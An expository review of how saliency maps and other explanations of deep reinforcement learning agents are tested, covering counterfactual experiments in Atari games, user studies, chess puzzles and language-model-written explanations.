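In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks from above. If a saliency map highlights the tunnel, people may naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Testing that conclusion requires moving the tunnel to see whether the agent aims at its new position, because a masking test can only check whether the tunnel's pixels affect the output.

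### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps of agents. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used the maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support.

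One of the three concerned a Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route. The researchers added an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent left it there and repeated its moves from training. Similar experiments could have tested most of the other claims, but some were too vague for any experiment to refute. For example, one paper reported that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because its saliency map shifted from the other cars to the mileage counter near the end of a stage.

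Researchers who look at a saliency map tend to assume that each bright patch is an object the agent recognises, and that the patches together make up a strategy. Atrey and colleagues attribute this partly to how people understand games: they sort what they see into objects and look for causes among them.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a standard form:

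{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the inference is that because the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. If that is true, the agent should treat a tunnel on the left of the wall much like one on the right.

The tester then has to move the tunnel without changing anything else about it. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring, alters pixels but not the game. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring the whole screen, alters the game but keeps the concept of interest. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters the concept too, for example by moving the player somewhere that calls for a different strategy. Saliency methods mostly use distortions, which are poorly suited to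 testing claims about tunnels or enemies.

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They trained one actor-critic agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man. For each altered game, they drew gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. Object maps, which Rahul Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, are made by hiding one whole object at a time.

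The first Breakout test shifted the pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, towards the paddle. A second test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and a third mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. The original saliency pattern did not reappear in either of these two tests. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended heavily on its position, which contradicts the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

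### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the agent's own character, possibly because the agent used the score to tell where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and compared each game with an unaltered one over the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The table shows how closely changes in reward tracked changes in the saliency of the display.

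| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced with a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. Someone looking only at the saliency maps would not have known whether the agent was playing well or about to die.

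The paper calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but it reports p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values are probably too low, because the test seems to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent. The relationship is weak in any case, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation. Part of it may also arise because the researchers set saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value after a death.

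### Distance from enemies

Enemies in the Amidar maps also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. The corresponding claim was that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency on the object maps ranged from −0.28 to 0.12 across the five enemies. (The paper also prints −0.298 for one enemy, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits a correlation of about −0.03.) When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

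Atrey and colleagues overstate their result when they report no correlation for the blur maps either. In the recorded frames, these maps gave correlations of −0.19 to −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. The correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Nearer enemies may have appeared brighter because blurring an enemy next to the player also blurs the player, which is nearly always salient. If so, an observer would see a real pattern in the maps but be wrong to conclude that the agent was tracking nearby enemies.

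### What these tests show about fidelity

None of the three tests shows that the maps were unfaithful. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score display as important, since changing it affected how well the agent played. Only the account of how the agent used the score lacked support.

The Breakout result is also compatible with a faithful map. Atrey and colleagues assume that an agent that has learned about tunnels will respond to them the same way wherever they are. If the agent has instead learned a habit tied to one part of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. An unfaithful map could change too, so the result doesn't show whether the map is faithful. It counts against the claim about aiming in either case.

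Another limitation is that, in Breakout and in the enemy experiment, the researchers measured how saliency changed but not whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel or avoided the moved enemy. The agent may have avoided enemies by some means that the maps did not reveal. The results come from one agent per game, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary because they are studying the method.

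"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which then has to be tested with an experiment on the game. In CoinRun, for example, an attribution map left open whether the agent was pursuing the coin, and moving the coin settled the question.

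### Pong with an invisible opponent

Pong is a clearer example of a reasonable map leading to a false conclusion. Delfosse and colleagues trained ordinary deep agents that beat the built-in opponent, and the agents' importance maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. A person would also need to watch these three objects, so the agents appeared from the maps to be playing sensibly.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It played as before and the ball was still visible, but the agents could no longer return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

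The explanation is that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6 percent in recorded play, so an agent can position its paddle by looking at the opponent instead of the ball. The maps had not revealed this. Delfosse and colleagues noticed it in a different agent, whose decisions they could read as a tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position.

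A hypothetical agent shows how a faithful map could have misled people here. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the average of the ball's height and the opponent's height. When both are at 120, it moves to 120 and returns the ball. A map that gave the ball and the opponent equal scores would be exactly right. If the opponent is then hidden and the network reads its height as 0, the agent moves to 60 and misses, because its paddle is only 16 pixels tall. The map correctly listed the inputs but didn't show how the agent combined them, and readers assumed it combined them as a human would.

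Delfosse and colleagues argue that the result casts doubt on the faithfulness of the maps. It is stronger evidence against the way people read them, since the maps did highlight the opponent. To show that the maps were wrong about the ball, the researchers would have had to hide the ball and find that the agents played just as well. The test also has the usual weakness of masking, because the agents had never seen a frame without an opponent. To address this, Delfosse and colleagues built a second version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They also retrained their readable agent without the opponent in its inputs. It learned to play both the original game and the one with the invisible opponent, so playing well does not require seeing the opponent.

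### An earlier reading of a Pong agent

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study their Pong agent, which beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, which hardly marked the ball as it approached and centred on it after the winning shot. They concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this opponent.

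Both accounts could be true, because the agents were different. The 2018 agent had a memory and received one frame at a time, while the later ones received four frames at once. The later agents also played a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which would disrupt any memorised series of moves.

However, the account by Delfosse and colleagues has better evidence than the 2018 one. They changed the game and saw the agents fail. Atrey and colleagues found no experiment supporting the 2018 account, which is one of the 46 claims they surveyed. An obvious test would have been to disturb the ball or the opponent slightly in mid-rally and see whether the agent adapted.

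### Can people predict what an agent will do?

Researchers can also test readers directly by asking them questions about an agent and checking their answers. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) with 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken a course on AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map each turn.

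One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw "reward bars", and a fourth saw both. Reward bars come from an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, such as damage to enemies or damage to friends:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c is a reward type, and the sum runs over all six types in the game. Each bar shows one of these Q-values, so a viewer can see, for example, that the agent prefers an attack because it predicts a reward for destroying an enemy fort.

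At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was uncertain (p = 0.086).

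The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. During training, some of its random moves had hit friendly units, so its Q-values still predicted friendly damage after training, when this no longer made sense. Eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

People can evidently describe an agent well without being able to predict its decisions. The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next and did not improve over the session. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, all four groups sometimes did no better than guessing. At three of the 14 decisions, the participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants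 with both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Two other studies of saliency maps had similarly modest results. Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) and found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from the maps and from plain screenshots. The maps did change the reasons people gave. In one situation, 60 percent of those with maps expected Pac-Man to keep going down and mentioned the dots below, while 75 percent of those with screenshots expected it to go left, nearly always because of a cherry there. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that maps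 for an image classifier helped people learn about some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output on new images.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Tobias Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to video summaries of Pac-Man agents. Participants saw clips of either important or randomly chosen states, with or without the maps. The choice of states made a large difference to how well people understood the agents. Adding the maps did not significantly help in most cases, although there was some evidence that they showed people what information an agent relied on.

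These results fit the goal-identification study described earlier, in which people given a saliency map did no better than chance. The hint-pixel survey was more encouraging, but there the maps only had to draw attention to a patch of pixels that did not belong in the game.

### Maps as hints for chess players

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000, the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods, including their own, SARFA.

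| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did considerably worse with the last two methods than with no map. The paper's text contradicts these figures by describing the Q-value maps as slightly better than nothing. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from the blur method's formula often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

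SARFA's result shows that its maps are good hints, but not necessarily good explanations. The maps explain the move that the chess engine chose, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in that move reveals part of the answer. A strong player could draw equally helpful maps without consulting the engine. Puri and colleagues also had three experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their markings better than the other methods' maps did. This comparison measures plausibility, because the experts marked what mattered for the correct move rather than what the engine's evaluation depended on.

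### Why ratings are not enough

Many researchers ask people whether an explanation is clear, satisfying or convincing. Because people cannot judge fidelity by inspection, their ratings measure plausibility.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested how well such ratings indicate quality. They taught two chess tactics to participants recruited online, using a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations. After practising, the participants solved new puzzles without help.

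The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher.

| Explanations during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For someone who solves a puzzle in two moves, 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and 0.102 to about 48. The difference between the useful and the empty explanations was significant, but satisfaction and perceived explanatory power did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

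With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The researchers had predicted that useful explanations would lead to significantly better test scores than no explanation, and that empty ones would be more satisfying than none, but neither happened. They also discarded about 44 percent of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, although the proportion was nearly the same in each group.

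Most papers on explainable AI don't even report user ratings. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and confirmed a test with people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. This is probably an underestimate, because they only checked papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation". They also cite a smaller survey of papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which 8 of 25, or about a third, included user testing.

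### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers propose judging explanations by whether they change what people can do, a property they call actionability. For debugging, they describe several tasks with answers that a researcher can check:

| Task | Question for the participant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do next? | People may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about long-term aims |
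| Goal | Which of these goals is the agent pursuing? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What change to the state would make it act differently? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

They recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to find out how much people can work out for themselves. They would still collect ratings, because comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether an explanation has made people confidently wrong. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked participants both to rank the parts of an agent's reward by how much the agent prioritised them and to rate whether the videos or graphs had helped.

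Performance on such tasks indicates usefulness better than ratings do, but neither measures fidelity. Anyone told "the agent will go north" could predict the next action perfectly without learning the reason for it. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this test therefore has to exclude explanations that state the action, even though some users may need to know it. People can also predict well from an unfaithful explanation. For example, "It is following the ball" would have predicted the Pong agents' moves very well until the opponent disappeared. A test of understanding should include some states in which a plausible but false explanation and the true one predict different actions.

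### Explanations written by language models

Most people find a list of attribution scores hard to read, so some researchers now ask a language model to turn it into a sentence or two. The language model then interprets the scores in place of the reader, and it may also misinterpret them. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested how well seven language models do this for agents that play Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

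For each of 15 states per game, the language model received the state, the agent's action, the integrated gradients scores, and a description of how the game works. Human experts then gave its explanation two scores from 0 to 2:

- **Soundness:** whether the explanation describes the effects of the action correctly and connects them logically to the agent's objective.
- **Fidelity:** whether it mentions the features with the highest attribution scores.

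Suppose a lander fires its left engine, and angle and rotation have the highest attribution scores. An explanation that mentions both left tilt and leftward rotation gets 2 for fidelity, one that mentions only the tilt gets 1, and one that names vertical speed instead gets 0.

Belouadah and colleagues compared a single answer with two ways of improving it. In the first, a model repeatedly criticised and revised its explanation and kept the best version. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples per game. These are some of the fidelity scores for Lunar Lander:

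| Model | Single answer | Repeated revision | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.87 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

The low scores are weak evidence about current models, since all the models tested are at least a year and a half old. Even among these, o1-preview got full marks in both games, so the test is too easy to separate strong models.

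A perfect fidelity score here means only that the text agrees with the attribution the language model was given. If the attribution is wrong about the policy, an explanation with a perfect score will repeat the error. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero cannot credit leg contact while the lander is in the air, so an explanation that correctly mentioned leg contact would not score any higher for it.

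The scoring rules also favour explanations that present the agent as pursuing its objective. An explanation that contradicts the objective gets 0 for soundness, which automatically makes its fidelity score 0. The paper gives "pushes left to move away from the pad" as an example of a wrong explanation, but a badly trained lander could be doing that. A developer looking for a proxy goal needs to know about such behaviour, and these rules would penalise a model for reporting it.

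Fidelity also adds little information beyond soundness, because the two measures are linked. For single answers in Lunar Lander, each model's average fidelity was within 0.03 of its average soundness.

Scoring explanations by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues tried scoring them by majority vote among three language models. The vote matched the experts' soundness score for 76 percent of explanations and their fidelity score for 72 percent. The models did worst on partly correct explanations, matching the experts' score for only one of the 12 that the experts had scored 1 for soundness. They tended to give full marks to fluent text that got some effects right and was vague about the rest, and human readers could easily make the same mistake.

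Neither kind of judge checked the explanation against the policy. A developer could do this by treating the explanation as a testable claim, in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend. If the explanation is that the lander fired its left engine to correct a tilt, the developer can run the same descent in the simulator with the craft level and see whether the engine still fires.
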